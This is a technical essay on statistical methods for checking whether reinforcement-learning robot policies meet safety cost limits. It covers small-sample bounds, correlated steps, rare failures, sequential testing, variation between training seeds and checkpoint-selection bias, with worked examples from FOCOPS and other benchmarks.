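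If ten runs have a mean of 1.9, the bound is below the average-speed limit of 2.0 only if their standard deviation is under about 0.17. A HalfCheetah could easily be that consistent, since it can't fall and every run starts from almost the same position, but a Humanoid that sometimes stumbles might not be. The published curves of Zhang and Ross don't settle this, because a shaded band for ten trained policies together is weak evidence of how much ten runs of one policy vary.

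### Costs with a long tail

The t bound relies on the sample mean being close to normally distributed. Violation counts often aren't normally distributed, because most runs may have few or no violations while a handful have very many.

A robot might have about 10 violations in 95% of its episodes and 400 in the other 5%, when it gets stuck in a fast gait. Its true mean is 29.5, which is over the limit. The probability that ten runs include no fast-gait episode is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. All ten costs are then close to 10, so the standard deviation is tiny and the t bound is barely above 10. A bound that should fail 5% of the time therefore fails about 60% of the time, and the sample gives no sign of the problem, because a sample without the rare episodes underestimates both the mean and the spread.

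With 59 runs, the chance that none shows the fast gait falls to 5%. But if exactly one run shows it, the t bound is about 27.7, still below the true mean. Across both cases, the bound fails about 20% of the time.

Zhang and Ross's ten run lengths for the discounted Humanoid are a real example of skewed data. The ordinary two-sided 95% t interval for their mean is −68 to 1,834 steps. A run can't have a negative length, so the normal approximation is poor here.

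In simulations, Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021, *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*) found that the t bound failed more than 5% of the time in small samples from a right-skewed distribution, and even from a uniform one. They also showed that for one log-normal distribution, the distribution of the mean of 80 observations is still visibly skewed, so the common rule that 30 observations are enough is unsafe.

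The bootstrap avoids the normal assumption by drawing many new samples of ten from the ten observed costs, with replacement, and taking the 95th percentile of their means as the upper bound. The new samples contain only costs that were observed, so if the fast gait never appeared in the ten runs, the bootstrap bound is also near 10. Bootstrap bounds also tend to be too low for small samples. For the ten episodes with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 15, the bootstrap would give roughly 27.4, compared with 28.7 from the t bound. Phan and colleagues list both methods among those without guaranteed coverage.

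### Bounds that assume only a range

A count of violations in 1,000 steps must lie between 0 and 1,000. Some bounds use only this fact and hold for every possible distribution within the range. Let R be the width of the range and α the permitted error, here 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality and a later bound by Maurer and Pontil give

$$U_{\mathrm H}=\bar X+R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}},\qquad U_{\mathrm{MP}}=\bar X+\sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}}+\frac{7R\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)}.$$

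The next table applies them to a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 15.

| Bound | Value with ten episodes | Episodes needed to reach 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student's t | 28.7 | 27 |
| Hoeffding | 407 | about 60,000 |
| Maurer–Pontil | 989 | about 2,100 |

Sixty thousand full-length episodes are 60 million steps, six times as many as a typical training run. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) explains that Hoeffding's bound is so wide because it allows for the largest variance that the range permits. Here that is a standard deviation of 500, although the measured one is 15. Maurer and Pontil use the measured value, which makes the bound much narrower in large samples, but their last term is very large when n is small. *STaR-Bets* (2025) makes the same criticism of empirical Bernstein bounds, the family to which theirs belongs.

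An older bound by Anderson uses the whole sample. It is the highest mean of any distribution that fits inside a band around the observed distribution of costs. For these ten episodes, it is about 385. Phan and colleagues proved that one version of their bound is never looser than Anderson's, and in their simulations it was often much tighter.

But better mathematics can't close the whole gap. Suppose every test episode costs 20. A policy whose episodes cost 1,000 with probability 1/196 and 20 otherwise has a mean cost of 25, and the chance that 585 of its episodes in a row all cost 20 is slightly more than 5%. So any method that assumes only the range of costs needs at least 586 episodes to put a 95% bound below 25. The t bound needs only 27 because it assumes that such rare, high-cost episodes don't happen.

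Narrowing the assumed range of rewards tightens the lower bound more than using a better formula does. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested trained policies on Safety-Gymnasium, with 10,000 episodes per policy and noise setting. On a navigation task, an unconstrained PPO robot had a mean reward of about 26 but a Hoeffding lower bound of −274. Their formula implies that they assumed rewards could span a range of 20,000. With a range of 100, the same data would have put the bound only 1.5 below the mean.

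For average speed, the natural upper limit is the robot's top speed. If every HalfCheetah run averages 1.9 and no run could average more than 11.5, it takes at least 287 runs to show that the mean is below 2.0 without further assumptions. An experimenter who relies on ten runs should explain why occasional very fast runs are implausible for that robot.

### Steps are not independent samples

Ten runs of 1,000 steps contain 10,000 measured speeds, and it is tempting to treat them as 10,000 observations. But a robot that is fast at one step is usually fast at the next. *Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size* (2017) gives the variance of a mean of N correlated values as

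$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar c)=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\Big(1+2\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\Big(1-\frac kN\Big)r_k\Big),$$

where σ² is the variance of a single value and r_k is the correlation between values k steps apart. For large N, the expression in brackets approaches a constant, the integrated autocorrelation time τ. The effective sample size is N/τ, the number of independent values that would give an equally precise mean.

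In a first-order autoregressive model, each step's deviation from the mean equals r times the previous deviation plus independent noise. The correlation between steps k apart is then rᵏ, and τ = (1 + r)/(1 − r). If r is 0.95, τ is 39, so 1,000 steps give an estimate of the mean about as precise as 26 independent steps would.

This error can change the conclusion about whether a policy meets the limit. Suppose a run of 1,000 steps has a mean speed of 1.9, and the speed at single steps has a standard deviation of 0.5. If we treat the steps as independent, the standard error is 0.016 and the upper 95% bound is 1.93, which is under the limit. If we allow for the correlation between steps, the standard error is about 0.10 and the bound is about 2.06, which is over the limit.

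The right correction depends on the robot. With r = 0.95, the correlation fades by about two thirds in 20 steps, which is one second for HalfCheetah and 0.16 seconds for Hopper. Real gaits also repeat, so the speed rises and falls within each stride. These swings partly cancel in the mean, and an autoregressive model with a positive r doesn't capture that cancellation. The slow two-state robot from the section on average cost has a correlation of 0.98 between steps, so its 5,000-step batch estimated the mean about as precisely as 50 independent steps would.

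Counting each run as one observation avoids the problem if every run has an independent start and independent noise. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks that run without resets, recommends counting runs rather than the jobs within them, because each job depends on the state left by earlier jobs. It also warns that statistical corrections for this dependence can be unreliable with few runs.

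*Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018) reports a simulation of website users in which clicks by the same user are correlated, as steps of the same run are. The true standard error was 0.0090, but treating every click as independent gave 0.0052. A confidence interval based on the smaller figure would be about 40% too narrow.

### Batch means for one long run

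A single run of 10,000 steps is a natural test of a long-run average, but it gives only one overall average, which isn't enough to estimate spread. The method of batch means divides the run into b consecutive batches of m steps, calculates the mean of each, and treats those means as b roughly independent observations. The t bound then applies with b in place of n.

The choice of m matters because, according to *Markov Chain Variance Estimation* (2024), batch size mainly determines the bias of the variance estimate, and the number of batches determines how noisy it is. The table shows this for a 10,000-step run with r = 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The true standard error of the mean is 0.031.

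| Steps per batch | Batches | Estimated standard error | t multiplier | Margin added to the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.015 | 1.65 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.028 | 1.66 | 0.047 |
| 500 | 20 | 0.031 | 1.73 | 0.053 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.031 | 6.31 | 0.197 |

(The standard errors come from the expected variance, so a single test would scatter around them, especially with two batches.)

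Batches of 10 steps are too short because neighbouring batches are still strongly correlated, which makes the estimated error half what it should be. *Batch size selection for variance estimators in MCMC* (2018) warns of this underestimation. Two batches of 5,000 steps are nearly independent, but two values give such a poor estimate of their spread that the multiplier becomes very large. About 20 batches of 500 steps each work well here. If the measured mean speed were 1.96, the upper bound would be 1.98 with batches of 10 and 2.01 with batches of 500.

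Batch means from a single run can't show behavior that never occurred in that run. If one start in ten leads to a fast, stable gait, a long run from any other start looks slow and steady throughout, and its batch means are very similar.

### An interval for cost divided by length

The pooled average, summed cost divided by summed steps, needs its own interval because both the top and the bottom of the fraction vary between runs. The delta method approximates the ratio by a straight line near its expected value. With the pooled average written as ρ̂, the cost of run i as C_i, its length as L_i and the mean length as L̄, the standard error is

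$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\rho)\approx\frac{1}{\bar L\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(C_i-\hat\rho L_i\big)^2}.$$

Each bracket is the difference between a run's actual cost and the cost a run of the same length would accumulate at the average rate. A long run therefore doesn't count as unusual just because its total cost is high.

The Humanoid from the previous section had five runs of 1,000 steps at a speed of 1.8 and five of 100 steps at 2.4. Its pooled average is 1.855. Each long run's total cost was 54.5 below the pooled average times its length, and each short run's was 54.5 above. The standard error is therefore 0.033. With the t multiplier for ten runs, the upper 95% bound is 1.92, which is below the limit of 2.0. The mean of the ratios was 2.10 with a standard error of 0.10, so its lower 95% bound is also 1.92, and the same ten runs are not enough to conclude that this average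 exceeds the limit.

Ten runs are few for a straight-line approximation, however, and Fieller's older method doesn't use one. Testing a speed limit of 2.0 means giving each run a budget of 2.0 per step and calculating its balance, C_i − 2.0L_i. The long runs each finish 200 under budget and the short ones 40 over. The mean balance is −80, with a standard error of 40 and an upper bound of about −7. The upper bound is negative, so the robot narrowly passes. Repeating the calculation for other limits shows that it passes at any limit above 1.976, so the delta method's bound of 1.92 was too low.

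Deng and colleagues compared the two methods for the ratio of two independent means, with 20 observations in each group. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in these proportions of 10,000 simulations:

| Data | Delta method | Fieller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 94.2% | 95.6% |
| Poisson | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Yes or no | 94.0% | 95.4% |

Deng and colleagues recommend the delta method for its simplicity, but they work with websites that have thousands of users. For ten robot runs of very different lengths, Fieller's method is worth the extra effort. They also advise making groups similar in size, because uneven groups add variance. For robots that stay upright, a common cap on run length makes the runs similar in length.

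### When the test finds no violations

For some hazards the experimenter counts bad episodes, such as those that exceed a limit of 25 violations, instead of averaging the cost. If the true rate of bad episodes is p, all of n independent episodes are good with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the upper 95% bound:

| Episodes, all good | Upper 95% bound on the rate of bad ones |
| --- | --- |
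| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If none of n independent episodes violates the constraint, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a violation per episode is close to 3/n when n is more than about 30. A robot that violates the constraint in a quarter of its episodes could still complete ten without a violation.

If k of the n episodes were bad, the bound is the value of p that solves

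$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom nj p^j(1-p)^{n-j}=0.05.$$

If k of n evaluation episodes are bad, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate of bad episodes is the rate at which k or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. One bad episode in ten gives an upper bound of 39%. Clopper and Pearson published this exact method in 1934. It doesn't use a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when the rate is near zero.

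Published bounds use different conventions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials. This is the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The one-sided 95% bound would be 86.1%.

Because counts are whole numbers, the exact method is usually a little too cautious. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues revived a tighter version in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024), which adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. After ten successful episodes, the upper bound on the failure rate is 21% for a typical draw, compared with 26% from the ordinary method. But when the random number is above 0.95, the bound is zero. Although the method is right 95% of the time overall, it would be hard to defend certifying a policy as perfectly safe on the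 basis of ten runs and a lucky draw.

GS and colleagues used the exact bound on Safety-Gymnasium's Ant velocity task. They called an episode unsafe if it had more than 100 violations, a looser limit than the 25 used in training. Their TRPO-Lagrangian robot had no unsafe episodes in 10,000, which gave an upper bound of 0.04% on the probability of an unsafe episode. The bound has an overall confidence of 90%, after a correction for testing several noise levels. Their PPO-Lagrangian robot was unsafe in 80% of episodes, so ten runs would almost certainly have been enough to reveal the problem. Approving a good policy takes many more runs than rejecting a bad one, for which a few are often enough.

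Researchers can run thousands of episodes in simulation. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 1,000 test episodes for each trained policy. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that tests on physical robots typically use 10 to 60 trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) therefore supplements a few real trials with simulated ones.

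Physical trials may also not be independent. Vincent and colleagues give the example of a robot tested while the sun sets, so the lighting changes from one trial to the next. Even if the trials are independent, the bound applies only to the conditions tested, so a bound from a thousand good runs on a flat floor doesn't apply to stairs.

### Repeated looks at the results

All the bounds so far assume that the experimenter fixed the number of runs in advance. In practice, people look at the results and then decide whether to continue.

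Suppose the aim is to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of episodes are bad. This takes 59 runs if none are bad, 93 if one is, and 124 if two are. Each plan is valid if chosen beforehand. But an experimenter who starts with 59 runs, then extends the test to 93 and then 124 after disappointing results, gets three chances to pass. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the chance of passing is 4.8% at 59 runs, but it rises to 7.5% by 93 runs and 9.3% by 124. With no limit on the number of extensions, the policy would eventually pass.

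Snyder and colleagues describe adding trials to an inconclusive fixed-size test as p-hacking, even when it is inadvertent. Sequential tests avoid this problem by controlling the overall false-positive rate across every check of the results. The 2025 sequential test by Snyder and colleagues compares the success rates of two policies and lets the evaluator stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier methods.

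Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the approach to any score with a known range. A simplified version for a speed limit works like a bet. Assume that no run can average more than 4, and start with a stake of 1. After each run with average speed X, multiply the stake by

$$1+\xi\,\frac{2-X}{2},$$

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen before the run. Slow runs increase the stake and fast runs reduce it. If the true mean is 2 or more, the stake can't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An experimenter can therefore check after every run and stop with 95% confidence as soon as the stake reaches 20.

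With ξ = 1, this takes 14 runs if every run averages 1.5, and 62 if every run averages 1.9. But a single run at 4 would permanently reduce the stake to zero, so practical methods use smaller bets and adjust them to the results so far. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) turns such bets into confidence bounds for a single mean. When betting is applied to the violation count, the largest permissible bet needs 586 episodes, the theoretical minimum derived above, if each episode costs exactly 20.

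To compare two policies, the 2026 test uses the difference between their scores instead of the difference from the limit. On data from robot manipulation tasks, it needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests. It also needed up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that record only success or failure, because a graded score contains more information. This is a good reason to record each run's cost and not only whether it met the limit.

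Using the same start states for both policies can also reduce the number of runs needed, if easy and hard starts affect both policies alike. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, calculates that detecting a difference of 20 percentage points in success rate takes 57 matched pairs at conventional statistical power. Two independent groups would need more. The survey also recommends that an evaluator who stops early report a confidence sequence, which stays valid however often the results are checked, instead of a fixed-sample interval.

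### Making rare failures common

When failures are very rare, testing is slow even in a simulator. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a policy for the four-legged Go2 robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 episodes. Ordinary testing would take about 2,800 episodes to find one failure and 280,000 to find 100, roughly enough to estimate the rate to within 10%. Fifty real trials would have less than a 2% chance of producing a failure.

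Importance sampling runs the dangerous cases more often than they would occur and then corrects for it. Let p(x) be the normal probability of condition x, and q(x) its probability in the test. A failure under condition x counts as w(x) = p(x)/q(x) failures, so the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w(x_i)\,\mathbf 1[\text{run } i \text{ fails}].$$

For example, suppose a robot gets a hard push in one episode out of 1,000 and falls in half of those, so it fails in 5 of every 10,000 episodes. If the test instead includes a hard push in half the episodes, each fall counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 failures. A test of 1,000 runs will produce about 250 falls, which gives an estimate of 250 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0005, the true failure rate. The relative standard error is about 5.5%. Ordinary testing would need about 670,000 runs to be equally precise.

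The method works this well only if the designer knows where the failures are. Suppose the robot also trips on its own in one out of 2,000 episodes without a hard push, which doubles the true failure rate to 0.001. The test includes only 500 episodes without a hard push, so there is a 78% chance that none of them contains a trip. The estimate is then about half the true rate, with a small standard error. If one trip occurs, it counts as two failures and raises the estimate to 0.0025. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies the method to language models, calls this problem under-coverage and warns that the resulting weights can become extremely large. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which a test distribution meant to cover two separate failure regions puts many of its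 samples in the harmless space between them.

If the test changes the random noise at every step, a run's weight is the product of its step weights, so the weights vary more as runs get longer. Even if each step weight is 0.95 or 1.05 with equal probability, 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps are worth only about 82 ordinary runs. With step weights of 0.9 and 1.1, they are worth less than a single ordinary run. In tests like those of Zhang and Ross, where the policy is deterministic and mainly the start varies, the experimenter can change only the start distribution, which gives each run a single weight.

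However, the start state of a robot still has many dimensions, and *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) notes that a good test distribution is hard to fit when there are more dimensions than data points. Phan and colleagues also point out that importance-weighted means can remain skewed well beyond 30 samples, which makes the t confidence bound unreliable for them. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) offers an estimator with a finite-sample guarantee instead. An easy safeguard is to reserve some runs for ordinary, unweighted sampling, which can turn up failures that the designer didn't anticipate.

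## Differences between training runs and the choice of a policy

The bounds in the previous section apply to one fixed policy. Training the same algorithm again with a different random seed produces a different policy, often with a different cost. The seed determines the network's starting weights, the random torques the robot tries, the small disturbance at each start and the order in which the algorithm processes its data. Small early differences can grow because each policy collects the data that shape the next one. *L18 2024fa Evaluation*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Wu, 2024), lists the random seed, the network architecture and the inherited code among the things to which reinforcement learning is highly sensitive.

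In testing, the network no longer changes, so a seed affects only the starting state and any random noise in the actions. Training seeds and test seeds are easy to confuse. One reviewer of the FOCOPS paper by Zhang and colleagues asked what a random seed influenced in their experiments and whether it meant a fixed starting configuration.

### Episodes and seeds

Let σ_p be the standard deviation of the true mean cost between policies from different training seeds, and σ_e the standard deviation of the cost between episodes of one policy. If an experimenter trains m policies and tests each for n episodes, the variance of the overall mean is

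$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{\sigma_p^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{mn}.$$

More episodes per policy reduce only the second term. Suppose σ_p is 10 violations and σ_e is 15:

| Policies | Episodes per policy | Total episodes | Standard error of the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2.5 |

With five policies, running a hundred times as many episodes barely reduces the standard error, which can't fall below 10/√5, or 4.47, however many episodes are run. Ten policies with half as many episodes each give a smaller standard error. But each added policy needs its own training run with a new seed, and a run of 10 million steps takes as much simulation as 10,000 full-length test episodes.

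The usual mistake is to treat all the episodes as independent. In this example, with ten policies and ten episodes each, that gives a standard error of 1.8 instead of the correct 3.5. The easy fix is to calculate one mean per policy and treat the ten means as the sample, since their spread reflects both sources of variation. Each point on Zhang and Ross's curves summarises 100 runs, but the sample size for a claim about their algorithm is ten.

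### An algorithm that complies and policies that don't

"This algorithm meets the limit" usually means that the average cost over all training seeds is below the limit, but someone installing a robot needs to know whether the particular policy it will run meets the limit.

Suppose an algorithm's policies have a mean cost of 22 against a limit of 25, with a standard deviation of 6 between policies. With 40 seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 20.1 to 23.9, so the algorithm meets the limit on average. But if the costs are normally distributed, 31% of its policies exceed the limit. Training with more seeds would narrow the interval without changing the share of policies that exceed the limit.

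The problem is worse for algorithms that target the limit exactly. In the 2020 comparison, FOCOPS's average cost on HalfCheetah was 152.36 ± 1.55, against a limit of 151.99. The 1.55 is half the width of a 95% bootstrap interval over ten seeds, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.6 between training runs. About half of those runs therefore probably ended over the limit, most of them by only a few units.

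### What the last 100 episodes measure

The main FOCOPS results come from training episodes. Zhang and colleagues plotted the average reward and cost of the last 100 episodes at each point in training. This requires no extra episodes because the algorithm already runs them to train, but the policy changes during those 100 episodes. With 2,048 steps per update and full-length episodes of 1,000 steps, the average covers about 49 successive policies, or the last tenth of a million-step run. If every episode ends after 100 steps because the robot falls, the average covers only about five policies.

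If the cost rises steadily from 146 to 158 over those 100 episodes, the curve ends at their average of 152, while the final policy has a cost of 158. Swings above and below the limit can also cancel out in the average. In the earlier example of a multiplier that lags behind the cost, the ten policies had an average cost of 25.2, just above the limit of 25, but their individual costs ranged from 10.8 to 40, and the user gets only the last policy.

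This was probably a minor problem in the FOCOPS experiments by the end of training. Zhang and colleagues reduced the policy's learning rate linearly to zero, so the rate averaged 5% of its starting value over the last tenth of training, and the final policies must have been fairly similar. Only the multiplier kept its full learning rate. Averages from the middle of training warrant more caution.

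### Noise in training and testing

The random noise that a policy adds to its torques in training helps it discover better actions. In the FOCOPS comparison, the noise had an initial standard deviation of about 0.61 for most algorithms and 0.37 for TRPO-Lagrangian, on a scale where HalfCheetah's torques range from −1 to 1. The algorithm adjusts this amount as it learns. Many experimenters, including Zhang and Ross, switch the noise off in testing. Software can also do this by default, as in a MathWorks example where the agent uses a deterministic policy in simulation.

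Noise can change the number of violations without changing the average speed. If a HalfCheetah's speed at each step is a chosen value plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, it has to choose a speed of about 3.01 to exceed the threshold of 3.21 on no more than 2.5% of its steps. Without the noise it has no violations, so a deterministic test makes it look much safer than it was in training.

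The error can also go the other way. If the noise made the robot's gait clumsy, and switching it off raised the speed by 8% to 3.25, every step would violate the constraint. Removing the randomness can also reduce reward. If the robot with two gaits, which runs one step in five, always took its most likely action, it would always walk, which would satisfy the constraint but lose half its speed.

The test should use whichever version of the policy, deterministic or stochastic, will control the robot. If that is the deterministic version, its cost should also determine whether the policy needs more training. Testing the deterministic version usually reduces the variation between episodes, σ_e, but not the differences between training seeds.

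### The best of twenty checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training. Experimenters often save many checkpoints and keep the one with the best test results, but those results then overestimate how good that checkpoint is.

Take a policy whose true cost is one standard error above the limit. Its measured cost falls below the limit in 16% of tests. If there are 20 such checkpoints and each gets its own independent test, the chance that at least one passes is

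$$1-0.841^{20}\approx 0.97.$$

An experimenter who tests 20 checkpoints will almost certainly find one that appears safe, even if the true average cost of all 20 is slightly above the limit. If every checkpoint's true cost is two standard errors above the limit, the chance is still 37%. Zhang and Ross test once every 100,000 steps, so 2 million steps of training would produce 20 checkpoints on their schedule.

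With ten episodes per test and a standard deviation of 15 between episodes, one standard error is 4.7 violations. The true cost of each checkpoint is then 29.7, but the lowest of the 20 measured costs will be about 21 on average. Shorter tests make this worse. A sample script in OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* loads every saved checkpoint and evaluates each for a single episode. That is enough to check that the files work, but anyone using the output to choose a policy would be relying mostly on luck.

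Real checkpoints differ in quality, so selection helps. Suppose their true costs average 30, with a standard deviation of 5. The checkpoint with the lowest measured cost among 20 will then have a measured cost of about 17 and a true cost of about 23, so roughly half of its apparent advantage is real. The experimenter was right to choose this policy, which is probably within the limit of 25, but publishing 17 as its cost would understate the true cost.

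The remedy is to test the chosen policy again on fresh episodes. The mean cost over a thousand episodes has a standard error of about 0.5, so the test would easily detect a true cost of 29.7. The alternative is to keep the original ten episodes and require a lower measured mean to allow for the 20 attempts. For 95% confidence overall, the mean would have to be below about 7.5, compared with 16.3 for a single policy chosen in advance. In a simulator, running fresh episodes is a much better choice. However, if the chosen policy fails and the experimenter uses the same episodes to look for a replacement, they no longer count as fresh.

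Choosing the settings of an algorithm creates the same bias. Zhang and colleagues tried six upper bounds on the multiplier for FOCOPS and for each of the two Lagrangian methods. For each method, they kept the best-performing bound that approximately enforced the limit. If the true average cost of all six settings were one standard error over the limit, at least one would appear to meet it 65% of the time. The bias for FOCOPS was probably small, because five of the six bounds gave nearly the same cost, averaging 50% or 51% of unconstrained PPO's across the six robots. CPO has no such bound and didn't get this extra tuning.

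### The FOCOPS test on unseen seeds

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate test of trained policies. For each algorithm and robot, they chose the training seed with the highest reward among those that met the cost limit at the end of training. They then ran its policy for ten episodes on ten unseen random seeds, using the same seeds for every algorithm. FOCOPS earned the most reward on five of the six robots.

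The next table shows its results, with 95% bootstrap intervals for cost. The last column is the average reward across all ten training seeds in the main comparison.

| Body | Cost limit | Test cost of chosen policy | Test reward of chosen policy | Training reward, all seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 103.12 | 105.21 ± 5.91 | 1,935 | 1,830 |
| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 158.39 ± 6.56 | 2,184 | 1,612 |
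| Hopper | 82.75 | 81.26 ± 0.88 | 2,446 | 1,953 |
| Humanoid | 20.14 | 21.58 ± 0.74 | 4,867 | 4,530 |
| Swimmer | 24.52 | 17.23 ± 1.64 | 39 | 32 |
| Walker2d | 81.89 | 73.35 ± 2.67 | 3,149 | 2,486 |

All six policies met their cost limits in training, but three had mean costs above them in the test. For Ant, the limit is well inside the interval. For HalfCheetah, the interval runs from 151.83 to 164.95 and barely includes the limit, so the data are consistent with a policy that meets the limit but fit one that exceeds it by several per cent better.

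On Humanoid the whole interval lies above the limit. A bootstrap interval from ten values is somewhat too narrow, but after the usual small-sample correction the lower end is still above the limit, at about 20.7. Checking six robots makes a chance excess more likely, but this one is too large to explain that way. The Humanoid policy exceeded its limit by about 7% under the test conditions, although Zhang and colleagues had chosen it partly because it complied.

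Selection is one possible cause of the difference between the training and test costs. Moving faster raises both reward and cost, so choosing the highest-reward run among those that seemed to meet the cost limit favours runs whose measured cost was low by chance. The difference could also arise because the training figure came from a series of earlier policies with noise in their actions. Zhang and colleagues do not state whether the test kept the noise, so the published numbers are not enough to separate these causes.

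The fresh test revealed a violation that the training results did not show, and Zhang and colleagues published it. However, the intervals cover only different episodes of one trained network, so they don't measure how the results would change with another training seed.

Zhang and colleagues chose the best seed for each algorithm to make the comparison fair. That makes sense for a user who plans to train ten policies and keep the best one. On HalfCheetah, the chosen policy earned 35% more than the average of the ten training runs. But the experiment carried out this selection procedure only once per algorithm and robot. Measuring its reliability would require repeating it with new sets of ten training seeds.

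### Ten policies, 1,000 episodes each

The 2026 experiments in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* compared eight methods on two tasks, with ten training seeds per method and 1,000 test episodes per seed. In one task, a simple vehicle follows a winding path that leaves its lane, but the vehicle must stay in the lane. In the other, a quadrotor follows a loop whose top is above a ceiling it must not cross. Each method therefore had 10,000 test episodes per task, compared with ten for each algorithm and robot in the FOCOPS test, and the results included every training seed.

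With this many fresh episodes, a short preliminary test would be enough to choose a checkpoint from each training run. A choice based on ten episodes might be mediocre, but the following 1,000 would give an unbiased measurement of the chosen checkpoint.

The quadrotor results for CPO show why the number of seeds still matters. CPO stayed below the ceiling in 70.0% of its 10,000 episodes. The table also gives an interquartile mean over the ten policies, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the values. With ten values, the usual code drops two from each end and averages the middle six. CPO's interquartile mean was 83.3%, or five sixths.

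Both numbers are consistent with seven policies that were safe in every episode and three that were never safe. The middle six values would then be five at 100% and one at 0%. So the 70% almost certainly means that training produces a useless policy three times in ten, rather than that the quadrotor hits the ceiling three times in ten under every policy.

If the 10,000 episodes were independent, the standard error of the 70% would be about half a percentage point. With ten policies that each always succeed or always fail, it is about 15 points, and running another million episodes with the same policies would not reduce it.

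A rival method called MPS showed the opposite pattern on the lane-keeping task. It was safe in 97.8% of episodes, with a narrow 95% interval for the interquartile mean, from 97.5% to 98.2%. Its policies were apparently much alike, each failing about once in 45 episodes. A different seed would therefore hardly help with MPS, whereas a short test would have been enough to find one of the good CPO policies.

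### Standard deviations, intervals and interquartile means

Published results often have the form "20 ± 5", but the 5 can mean several things. It may be the standard deviation between policies, which measures how much training runs differ and stays about the same as seeds are added. It may also be half the width of a confidence interval, which reflects how precisely the experiment measured the average and shrinks with more seeds. If the mean is 20 and the limit is 25, a standard deviation of 5 implies that about one policy in six violates the limit. If 5 is instead half the width of a 95% interval over ten seeds, the standard deviation is about 7, and closer to one policy in four violates the limit.

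Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 bootstrap samples for their intervals because they had only ten seeds, but more bootstrap samples can't make up for having few training runs. Their intervals are about 18% narrower than ordinary t intervals from the same data would be.

Interquartile means are useful for rewards, where one unusually good or bad run can distort a comparison. They are risky for costs because the runs they discard may be the dangerous ones. Suppose four policies have a cost of 20 and a fifth has a cost of 60. The ordinary mean is 28, over the limit of 25, but the interquartile mean is 20. The results of Belouadah and colleagues reported earlier are interquartile means over five seeds, so they could have excluded a single bad seed entirely.

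An interquartile mean can also make a method look less safe than it is. On the lane-keeping task, a Lagrangian version of SAC was safe in 30.0% of all episodes but had an interquartile mean of 16.7%, which is consistent with three policies that were always safe and seven that never were. Readers can work this out because the 2026 table gives both averages. The table also lists each method's worst violation, which an average doesn't show. CPO's worst violation on that task was 76.94 metres, in a lane that extends 1.8 metres to either side of its centre.

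All of these measures are less reliable with few seeds. The next table uses a t interval for the mean, the exact bound from the previous section for yes-or-no results, and the usual code for interquartile means.

| Seeds | Half-width of the 95% interval for the mean, in standard deviations | Upper 95% bound on the share of violating policies, if none violates | Values dropped at each end by an interquartile mean |
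| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.5 | 63% | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 45% | 1 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 26% | 2 |

Three seeds are nevertheless common. FSRL's *Benchmarks* averages its curves over three seeds, including those for the velocity tasks, as did Ray and colleagues in their Safety Gym experiments. If an algorithm produces a bad policy in one training run out of five, there is a 51% chance that none of three runs will produce one. With three values, the usual interquartile mean equals the ordinary mean. Three seeds can still show a large difference in average reward, but they provide very little information about how often training produces a bad policy.

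Some published standard deviations combine variation between episodes with variation between seeds. OmniSafe's benchmark script trains with five seeds, and OmniSafe reports FOCOPS's cost on Humanoid as 13.86 ± 39.33. Costs can't be negative, so five policy means that average 13.86 can have a standard deviation of at most 31. The 39.33 must therefore come from more than five values, probably the costs of single episodes. At least one of those values must have been above 110, more than four times the limit of 25, although the average is well below the limit.

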